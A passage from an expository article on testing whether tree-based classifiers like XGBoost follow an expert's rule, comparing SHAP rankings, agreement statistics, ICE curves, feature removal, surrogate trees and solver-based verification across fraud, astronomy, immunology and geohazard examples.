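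Sovrano must also have counted a partial match as "exact" for the disconnected range "1, 3 or 5", perhaps a rule that covered one of the three values. One path through a tree can describe only an unbroken range, so no single extracted rule can express this condition. Yet RuleSHAP got a perfect score on GPT-4o's six directly measured pairs, one of which has it.

### Different rules that select similar cases

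Most of the failures were near misses, in which the extracted rule affected the right output but had a wrong threshold or condition. Sovrano therefore also measured whether the top rule selected the same topics as the planted one. The measure was the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

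TP are the cases that both rules select, and TN are the cases that neither selects. FP are the cases that only the extracted rule selects, and FN are the cases that only the planted rule selects.

RuleSHAP found the exact rule almost twice as often as RuleFit, but the cases its top rules selected were hardly any closer to the right ones. The median was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit.

Two rules with a correlation of this size can still disagree on many flagged payments. In the earlier example, the payment rule flagged 2% of payments with a 30-day limit and 3.5% with a 60-day limit. If the 30-day version were the planted rule and the 60-day version the extracted one, their correlation would be 0.75, but the planted rule would let through 43% of the payments that the extracted rule flags.

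An unnecessary condition can lower the correlation even less. If the extracted rule has the right thresholds but also requires that the payment not come from a country that accounts for 5% of payments, the correlation is about 0.97. A rule can also use the wrong feature and still select most of the right cases, if that feature is closely related to the right one. Agreement on cases is therefore strong evidence for a particular rule only if the data include enough cases that similar rules would classify differently.

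### Simulated data and tree models

XGBoost only helped to extract the rules in the experiment with language models, so that experiment provides little evidence about explaining XGBoost itself. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, tested this more directly. They simulated 1,500 cases with ten features, each ranging from −5 to 5. The first two features largely determine the class. A case usually belongs to class 1 if both are positive, class 2 if both are negative, and class 3 if one is positive and the other negative.

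XGBoost classified 94% of the test cases correctly, and the two planted features had the highest mean absolute SHAP values. Lin and Fukuyama call the other eight features noise, but their formula gives each one a small random weight, so these features should have small but nonzero SHAP values.

Class 3 follows an "exactly one" rule, which a case can satisfy in two ways. The ranking doesn't show this. But when Lin and Fukuyama drew a map that places cases with similar SHAP values close together, the two kinds of class 3 case formed separate clusters. A map of the raw data showed no such clusters.

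This was a fairly easy test, with two strong features, eight weak ones and no correlation between them. A single XGBoost ranking did much worse in the simulation by Xiang and colleagues described earlier, which had more features than cases.

SHAP can also give credit to noise that the model has fitted. Spadaccini and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on five features, with about 80% of its variation random. SHAP values for a random forest showed spurious effects for irrelevant features. This may not be an error in SHAP, because a forest that splits on an irrelevant feature does use it.

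Correlated features also make SHAP values harder to interpret. Barr and colleagues added two redundant and two nuisance features to a dataset with two informative ones and trained a neural network on all six. The redundant features changed the SHAP values substantially, and adding up the parts did not restore the original model's values. Adding up the values of near-duplicates, as suggested earlier, is therefore only a partial remedy, because a model trained with extra features may also compute something different.

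*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations of linear models, single decision trees and neural networks generally became less faithful as the correlation between features increased. Its measure of faithfulness compares the credit an explanation gives a feature with the change in the model's output when that feature is unknown and the others are known. If two features are almost identical, the known one reveals the other, so the change is close to zero however much the model uses the unknown feature. Some of the decline may therefore come from the measure rather than the explanations.

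SHAP is less reliable for explaining single predictions than for identifying which features matter overall, partly because TreeSHAP can credit features on branches that a case never reaches. Campbell and colleagues measured this credit in random forests trained on simulated data with 200 informative and 200 uninformative features. It could be large for the informative features and was smaller for the uninformative ones. In a second simulation, TreeSHAP gave the most informative features more credit than the team's own method, Eject, did, and gave the least informative features less. So the extra credit can distort the explanation of one case but still help separate informative features from uninformative ones over many cases.

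### Which rules suit SHAP

In these experiments, SHAP did best when a few features had strong effects and overlapped little with the others. The form of the rule mattered less for the ranking. In the language models, SHAP scored 0.40 on one-feature rules, 0.40 on conjunctions and 0.37 on disconnected ranges, although the one-feature score comes from only one pair per model.

A disconnected range is easier to see in a SHAP plot than in a list of extracted rules. Suppose a model outputs 1 when a feature is 1, 3 or 5 and 0 when it is 2 or 4, and all five values are equally common. The average output is 0.6, so the feature's SHAP value is 0.4 at 1, 3 and 5 and −0.6 at 2 and 4. A dependence plot would show the whole alternating pattern, which no single path through a tree can represent.

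A single SHAP value would not be enough to show a planted rule. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that single SHAP explanations are uninformative even for additive models, if each feature's curve can have any number of steps. A feature's SHAP value at 3 does not determine its SHAP value at 4, so the plot needs cases at every level of the feature.

Conjunctions are harder to identify, because SHAP can rank both features highly whether the model joins them with "and" or "or". SHAP interaction values can distinguish "and" from "or", but none of these experiments measured how often these values recover a planted conjunction from a boosted classifier.

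## Which tests would show that the model has learned the rule?

A bank can test a classifier it already uses by running it on any payment, retraining it without a feature, or examining every leaf, though it can't plant a rule in it. Some of these tests take minutes but provide little evidence, while the most demanding one can prove that the rule holds for every possible payment.

### Comparing decisions

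The simplest test leaves SHAP out and compares the flags. Suppose the payment rule and the model each flag 100 of 1,000 payments, and 60 of those payments are the same:

| | Model flags | Model doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| Rule flags | 60 | 40 |
| Rule doesn't flag | 40 | 860 |

They agree on 920 payments, or 92%. That sounds close, but a model that never flagged anything would agree with the rule on 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

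κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the rule and the model each flagged as many payments as they actually do, but independently of each other. pₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ is 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. The model that never flags anything has a κ of 0.

A low kappa rules out an exact copy of the rule, but a model could still contain the rule and flag other payments as well. Such a model would flag nearly all the payments that the rule flags. The model in the table flags only 60 of those 100, so it doesn't contain the rule, at least at this cut-off. If the other 40 all scored just below the cut-off, lowering it slightly would recover them, so the comparison is worth repeating at several cut-offs.

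Astronomers have made a comparison of this kind for stellar flares, which are sudden bursts of X-rays from stars. Their usual rule fits a flare-shaped curve to a source's brightness over time, and accepts the source if the curve improves on a flat line by at least five standard deviations. Pasquato, Marelli and colleagues (2025), in *Stellar flare detection in XMM-Newton with gradient boosted trees*, trained a boosted classifier on 108 features, including the one in this rule. That feature was far ahead of the rest, with a permutation importance of 0.059 against 0.010 for the runner-up. (They used SHAP only to explain single cases.)

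The decisions were very different:

| | Precision (share of flagged sources that are flares) | Recall (share of flares found) |
|---|---|---|
| Five-sigma rule | 33.4% | 89.5% |
| Boosted classifier | 82.4% | 73.3% |

The test set had 2,771 sources, about 190 of them with flares, so the percentages imply that the rule flagged about 510 sources and the classifier about 170. Even if the rule flagged all 170 of the classifier's sources, kappa could not exceed 0.45. The cut-off explains only part of the gap, because when Pasquato and colleagues lowered the classifier's cut-off until it found as many flares as the rule, its precision was still 66.0%, about twice the rule's.

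The disagreements are usually more informative than the kappa. If the 40 payments that only the model flags all come from accounts between 30 and 60 days old, the model probably has a different age limit. If the 40 that only the rule flags come from new customers with many past payments, the model may be using the number of payments in place of the account's age. Some apparent errors are problems with the labels. The flare classifier accepted one source that shows an obvious flare, but this counted as an error because the labels included only flares from stars and no known star lies at the source's position.

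Ordinary data may contain few cases on which similar rules differ, so it helps to make some up. Three invented payments are enough to separate the heuristic from three rivals:

| Test payment | Heuristic | "Or" instead of "and" | 60-day limit | Fewer than five past payments instead of a new account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000, ten-year-old account, 300 past payments | No flag | Flag | No flag | No flag |
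| $5,000, 45-day-old account, 20 past payments | No flag | Flag | Flag | No flag |
| $5,000, ten-day-old account, 20 past payments | Flag | Flag | Flag | No flag |

The four columns all differ, so the model's three outputs can match at most one of them. In practice, the analyst would repeat each test with different countries, times of day and so on, since these may also affect the output. The invented payments also need to be realistic. The model's output for a ten-day-old account with 5,000 past payments is little evidence of how it treats real customers.

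This kind of test can refute a rule with a single payment, but it can't confirm that a rule is correct, because a fourth rival rule that nobody thought of might give the same three answers as the heuristic.

### Checking thresholds and joint effects

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve extends the test from a few hand-picked payments to a whole range of values. It plots the model's output for one case as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. If the model follows the payment rule, the curve for a new account jumps at about $1,000 as the amount rises, and the curve for an old account stays flat and low. If the model instead joins the two conditions with "or", the curve for a new account is flat and high, and the curve for an old account jumps at about $1,000.

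A SHAP dependence plot can show the threshold too, but it can also have a step where the prediction doesn't change. An ICE curve plots the prediction itself, so it doesn't have this problem.

For the flare classifier, Pasquato and colleagues drew ICE curves for 100 randomly chosen sources. As the feature in the astronomers' rule increased, the predicted probability of a flare rose slowly, then steeply, and then levelled off. The rule has a sudden step at five, so the model had not copied its threshold exactly. The curves were mostly parallel, which suggests that this feature interacted little with others.

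Unlike the first feature's curves, most of the curves for the second feature, the gap between a source's highest and median brightness, were flat. The gap raised the probability only for sources that already looked suspicious on other grounds. An "and" between conditions produces this pattern in a boosted model, and a ranking of features could not have revealed it.

SHAP interaction values summarise such patterns over many cases. Their sign separated "and" from "or" in the earlier yes-or-no models, but the values for a boosted classifier are usually in log-odds, where they can be zero under either rule. Suppose a model starts at −6 and adds 4 for a large amount and 4 for a new account:

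| Payment | Log-odds | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | −6 | 0.2% |
| One condition | −2 | 12% |
| Both conditions | 2 | 88% |

The model just adds the two effects, so the interaction value is zero. But with a cut-off of 50%, it flags a payment only if both conditions hold, as the rule does. If the model started at −2 instead, it would flag a payment on either condition, and the interaction value would still be zero. An analyst who finds no interaction in log-odds still has to check which side of the cut-off each combination falls on.

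These plots can show a misplaced threshold or the wrong logic, but only for the features and cases someone chooses to plot. With 108 features there are 5,778 pairs, before counting larger combinations.

### Removing features

Another approach is to take a feature away and see what happens. There are two ways to do it, and they answer different questions.

**Masking** removes a feature's information without retraining the model, for example by shuffling the feature's values among the cases. If the predictions change, the model uses the feature. The **refit test** deletes the feature, trains a new model on the rest, and measures how much performance falls. If it falls a lot, the feature is necessary for good performance on the task.

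When features are correlated, shuffling a feature and refitting the model without it can give different results. Suppose a fraud model splits on account age, and nearly all new accounts have fewer than five past payments. Shuffling the ages would worsen many predictions. But a model refitted without account age could split on the number of payments instead and do almost as well. That result wouldn't show that the original model made no use of account age, because the refit test evaluates a different model.

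| Does masking change the predictions? | Does performance fall after refitting? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the feature, and nothing else replaces it |
| Yes | No | The model uses the feature, but another one can take its place, or the feature adds only noise |
| No | No | The model doesn't use the feature, or barely does |
| No | Yes | Probably chance variation between training runs |

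If the original model uses account age and the number of payments interchangeably, masking only one of them may change little, so near-duplicates should be masked together. Shuffling, like interventional SHAP, creates combinations of feature values that never occur in real data.

A cancer study from November 2026 shows how different the two questions can be. A neoantigen is an altered protein fragment that appears on tumour cells and may provoke an attack by the immune system. In *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, González (2026) trained 12 families of models to predict which of 199 fragments provoke such an attack. The seven features included the gene each fragment came from and the variant of HLA, the molecule that displays the fragment on the cell's surface.

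The top feature depended on the model family. In the five families that give every gene its own weight, such as logistic regression, the gene accounted for 68.7% to 81.7% of the total SHAP importance. In the six tree-based families, it accounted for at most 3.7%, and the HLA variant ranked first. In XGBoost, the HLA variant accounted for 39.6%, the fragment's length for 34.6%, and the gene for none. An immunologist whose rule of thumb relied on the HLA variant would therefore have found a match with XGBoost but not with logistic regression on the same data.

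González used refitting to decide between them. The scores are balanced accuracies, for which 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Features | Average of the 12 families | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.719 | 0.718 |
| Without the gene | 0.714 | 0.718 |
| HLA variant only | 0.686 | 0.701 |
| Without the gene or the HLA variant | 0.629 | 0.659 |

Removing the gene made almost no difference. Removing the HLA variant as well lowered the scores of all 12 families. With so few fragments, the score for any one family varies a lot between test sets, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in every family.

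To check where the gene's SHAP values came from, González also shuffled the gene, HLA and tumour-type labels among the fragments so that they carried no information, then retrained the models and computed SHAP again. In four of the five families that had favoured the gene, the shuffled gene column received the same share of importance as the real one. In the tree-based models, the real HLA column received 2.3 to 4.3 times the share of the shuffled one.

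This is only partly a failure of SHAP, although González presents it as one. The data contain 173 genes for 199 fragments, and the published counts imply that 153 fragments come from a gene that appears only once. A model that gives each gene a weight can memorise the answers for those fragments, and it does use the gene when it predicts them. The SHAP values correctly reflected that use. They could not show that the memorised weights would be useless for new fragments, partly because González computed them on the training fragments. Computing them on held-out fragments might have exposed the problem without any shuffling.

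The shuffled-label check can also be too strict. For linear discriminant analysis, the most accurate family, none of the seven features, including the HLA variant, beat its shuffled counterpart. Yet that family's score fell from 0.713 to 0.649 without the HLA variant.

Kahn, Arjel and colleagues (August 2026) made refitting a condition for accepting a SHAP ranking in *Which Site, and When*, a study of natural hazards in the Himalaya. They trained boosted trees on five features to tell glacial lakes that had burst through their natural dams from similar lakes nearby that had not. SHAP ranked the ruggedness of the surroundings first, then yearly rainfall and elevation. The researchers deleted these three features, refitted the model, and accepted the ranking only if the AUC fell by more than 0.02.

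The lake model passed this test because its AUC, which was 0.76 with all the features, fell by about 0.1 without some of them. In a version for Nepal alone, the drop was nearly 0.2. A similar model for landslides failed because its AUC hardly changed. Kahn and colleagues explain that the landslide model's features overlap so much that no small group is essential, and they decline to say what that model relies on.

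Their caution is sensible, but they overstate the reason for it when they write that a model which keeps its skill after the deletion was not really using the deleted features. The landslide model may well have relied heavily on its top three features, and the refitted model may have switched to the substitutes. Masking the features in the original model would have shown whether it used them. The lake result also needs a comparison with other deletions, since removing any three of the five features might hurt performance. In the tutoring study, Padi and colleagues made such a comparison, and the AUC fell far less when they removed random features than when they removed the top five.

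A feature can also pass the refit test because it reflects where the data were recorded. Kahn and colleagues first compared the burst lakes with lakes from all over High Mountain Asia and got an AUC of 0.92. Most of that came from geography, because recorded bursts cluster in the wet southern ranges and the comparison lakes included many from dry Tibet. Refitting that model without rainfall would probably have lowered its AUC a lot, even though rainfall mainly indicated where people had kept records. Deleting features can also understate their importance if parts of them remain elsewhere in the data, as may have happened with the false-success detector.

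Removing features doesn't show how the model combines them, which is the main limitation of this test for rule recovery. A model that flags payments on "amount or account age" would perform worse if either feature were removed, and so would a model that requires both.

### Extracting rules with surrogate trees

To see the classifier's logic, an analyst can train a surrogate tree, a shallow decision tree that imitates the classifier by learning from its predictions instead of the true labels. If the tree were "Is the amount over $1,000? If so, is the account under 30 days old? If so, flag", the analyst could compare it with the payment rule line by line. RuleFit and RuleSHAP extract lists of rules for the same purpose.

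The usual measure of quality is **fidelity**, the share of new cases in which the surrogate predicts the same class as the original. Pensa, Crombach and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SHAP-driven Co-clustering and Shallow Decision Trees to Explain XGBoost*, compared three methods on 20 public datasets. Averaged over the datasets, their published results are:

| Method | Trees | Fidelity | Questions per prediction |
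|---|---|---|---|
| XCCSHAP | 4.1 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| XGBTA | 1 | 0.90 | 7.1 |
| MaSDT | 7.3 | 0.88 | 2.7 |

XCCSHAP, the team's own method, groups cases with similar SHAP values and trains a separate tree for each group, using only that group's most important features. XGBTA prunes the XGBoost model and merges what is left into a single tree. MaSDT groups similar cases without using the model's internals. The difference in fidelity between XCCSHAP and XGBTA was not statistically significant.

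Fidelity varied widely between datasets. XCCSHAP reproduced every XGBoost prediction on US congressional voting records, but only 62% on a heart-disease dataset with five classes. A surrogate that disagrees with the model in 38% of cases is poor evidence of what the model has learned.

Fidelity is a form of raw agreement, so when flags are rare it can be high even if the surrogate and the model follow different rules. If the model used the 30-day age limit from the earlier example and the surrogate used the 60-day one, fidelity would be 98.5% but kappa only 0.72.

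The surrogate's format also affects how easily it can be compared with an expert's rule. XCCSHAP's trees are short, but finding the tree that applies to a new case requires computing the case's SHAP values and matching them to a group, and no one could write that step as a short rule. XGBTA's single tree is easier to compare with a heuristic, though seven questions is already a lot. Building it for a census dataset of about 48,000 people took more than 53 hours, while XCCSHAP took 17 minutes and MaSDT at most three.

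A surrogate is most useful for suggesting a rule that the analyst can then test on the model itself.

### Proving that a rule holds

All the tests so far use a sample of cases. A test of a boosted classifier can cover every case, because the model's feature thresholds divide all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and the output is constant within each.

There are usually too many regions to check one by one. Ten features with 20 thresholds each give 21^10 regions, or about 17 trillion. However, a solver can rule out large groups of regions at once by logical deduction. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, a 2019 paper, translated XGBoost models into a form that such solvers accept, assuming for simplicity that every feature was yes-or-no.

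The translation turns each tree into nested if-then-else statements and adds up their results. Take a model with a base score of −2 in log-odds and two trees:

- **Tree 1** adds 2.5 if the amount is over $1,000 and the account is under 30 days old, and −0.5 otherwise.
- **Tree 2** adds 0.4 if the customer has made fewer than five payments, and −0.8 otherwise.

The model flags a payment if the total is above 0. To check that it flags every large payment from a new account, the analyst uses the solver to search for an exception, which would be a payment with an amount over $1,000, an account under 30 days old, and a total of 0 or less. Under the first two conditions, tree 1 always adds 2.5. Tree 2 can still add −0.8, which makes the total −0.3. The model therefore breaks the rule for some payments, such as a $5,000 payment from a ten-day-old account with 20 past payments.

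If tree 2 added −0.3 instead of −0.8, the lowest possible total would be 0.2. The solver would find no exception, which would prove that the rule holds for every possible payment.

A model that flagged every payment would pass this check, so to prove that the model is equivalent to the rule, the analyst also has to check that it never flags a payment when either condition fails. The two-tree model passes this second check, since its highest total for such a payment is −2 − 0.5 + 0.4 = −2.1. A model that contains the rule and adds to it should pass the first check and fail the second.

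Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, ran checks of this kind on models that predict the sideways sliding of ground in earthquakes. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, with four features: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest open edge (such as a riverbank), slope, and shaking strength. Kumar wrote down four rules that an engineer would expect any model to obey and used the Z3 solver to test whether the models obeyed them. The models included XGBoost and explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which add up a separate curve for each feature and a few joint terms for pairs. Some versions had constraints that forced the predicted risk to move in the expected direction as a feature increased.

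| | XGBoost | XGBoost, constrained | EBM | EBM, all four features constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundwater deeper than 5 m: predict no sliding | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Stronger shaking never lowers the risk | Fails | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| More than 2.5 km from an edge and shaking below 0.35 g: predict no sliding | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| The same, on flat ground | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
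| Accuracy | 82.5% | 69.3% | 80.1% | 67.2% |

The third rule has the same "if A and B" form as the payment rule. Ordinary XGBoost broke it by predicting a 54% chance of sliding at a site 2.501 km from an edge, with shaking of 0.33 g. Only four of the 7,291 sites met both conditions, and none had slid, so testing on held-out data would almost certainly have missed this failure.

SHAP values alone would probably not have revealed that the model failed to follow the groundwater rule. At one site with groundwater 5.65 m down, XGBoost gave a 91% chance of sliding. The SHAP values were 1.67 for distance, 0.61 for shaking, 0.52 for slope and −0.12 for groundwater. An engineer would see three plausible reasons for the prediction. The values correctly showed that groundwater had little effect on the prediction, but under the engineers' rule, groundwater that deep should have ruled out sliding regardless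 of the other features.

A failed check shows that at least one exception exists, but not how many there are or how much they matter. Several of Kumar's exceptions lie just past a threshold and just over the 50% cut-off. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents XCount, a program that estimates the number of regions in which changing chosen features, such as a person's age or sex, can change the output by more than a set margin. A bank could use a similar count to see how widely its model departs from a rule. But a model could have millions of faulty regions in which no payment ever falls, so the solver should search only realistic inputs. Kumar limited the search to the ranges seen in Christchurch, which still allows unrealistic combinations of values.

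How long a check takes depends heavily on what is being checked. Kumar's XGBoost model had 100 trees, up to five questions deep, with 2,380 leaves in all, and the solver found each exception within a second. Proving that stronger shaking never lowers the risk in the constrained version took 480 seconds, because the solver had to compare two inputs at once. Kumar also found that checking the 100 trees separately took only 0.6 seconds. If no tree's output falls as shaking increases, their sum can't fall either. If one tree's output does fall, this check can't settle whether the model breaks the rule, because the other trees may make up for it. One check on an EBM took 1,331 seconds.

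Larger models may take far longer to test. Naik and colleagues note that testing whether a tree ensemble is sensitive to chosen features is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their benchmarks had 10 to 100 trees, each three to six questions deep. Kumar cites a tool that has handled 800 trees, which suggests that many models in practical use can be tested, especially if they have few features.

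Solvers can also explain single predictions by finding the minimal sets of features that guarantee them, as described earlier. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes a method for boosted trees that starts with all the features and tries removing each in turn, keeping a feature only if the guarantee fails without it. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), this takes one solver check per feature, although finding the set with the fewest features overall is harder.

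These sets distinguish "and" from "or" directly. For a large payment from a new account, guaranteeing a flag takes both features under "and", but only one of them under "or". Létoffé and colleagues also describe the reverse question of which features would have to change to alter the prediction. Under "and", changing either feature can remove the flag, while under "or" both must change. But the guarantee applies only to the exact values of one payment, such as $5,000 from a ten-day-old account. Only the full check covers every amount over $1,000 and every account under 30 days old.

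### Using a readable model instead

If it matters this much whether the model follows a rule, it may be easier to train one that people can read. The cost in accuracy is often small:

| Task | Boosted trees | Readable model | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding ground | 82.5% | 80.1% (EBM) | Accuracy |
| Bursting glacial lakes | 0.76 | 0.77 (tree with three levels of questions) | AUC |
| Neoantigens | 0.718 (XGBoost) | 0.760 (linear discriminant analysis) | Balanced accuracy |

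Some of these comparisons make the readable model look better than it is. Kahn and colleagues chose the features for their small tree from the SHAP ranking of the full model, so the tree benefited from what the full model had learned. González's linear model was the best of 12 families, and its lead over XGBoost is well within the variation between test sets. With only 199 fragments, there was also little for a complex model to learn. In three of five rounds, the best setting for XGBoost was trees with a single split, which makes the model additive. For sliding ground, the best of Kumar's 12 unconstrained XGBoost models reached 84.2%, which widens the gap to about four points.

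The loss in performance is much larger if "readable" means a single threshold. At the same recall, the astronomers' rule for flares had half the precision of the boosted classifier, so people would have to inspect about twice as many sources to find the same number of flares. Pasquato and colleagues also retrained their classifier on its six most important features. Precision fell only from 82.4% to 77.8% and recall from 73.3% to 70.9%, but the retrained classifier was still a boosted model with too many trees to read.

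Forcing a model to follow the experts' rules lowers its accuracy more than making it readable does. Constraining all four features of the EBM lowered its accuracy from 80.1% to 67.2%, and the model still broke the groundwater rule, predicting a 50.3% chance of sliding at a site where the water was 5.003 m down. The constraints control only whether the predicted risk rises or falls with each feature, so they can't guarantee that the risk stays below a cut-off.

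A readable model can break an expert's rule as easily as XGBoost does, but the reason is easier to find. In the unconstrained EBM, deep groundwater lowers the predicted risk, but at sites very close to an edge, the contributions from distance, slope and shaking outweigh that reduction.
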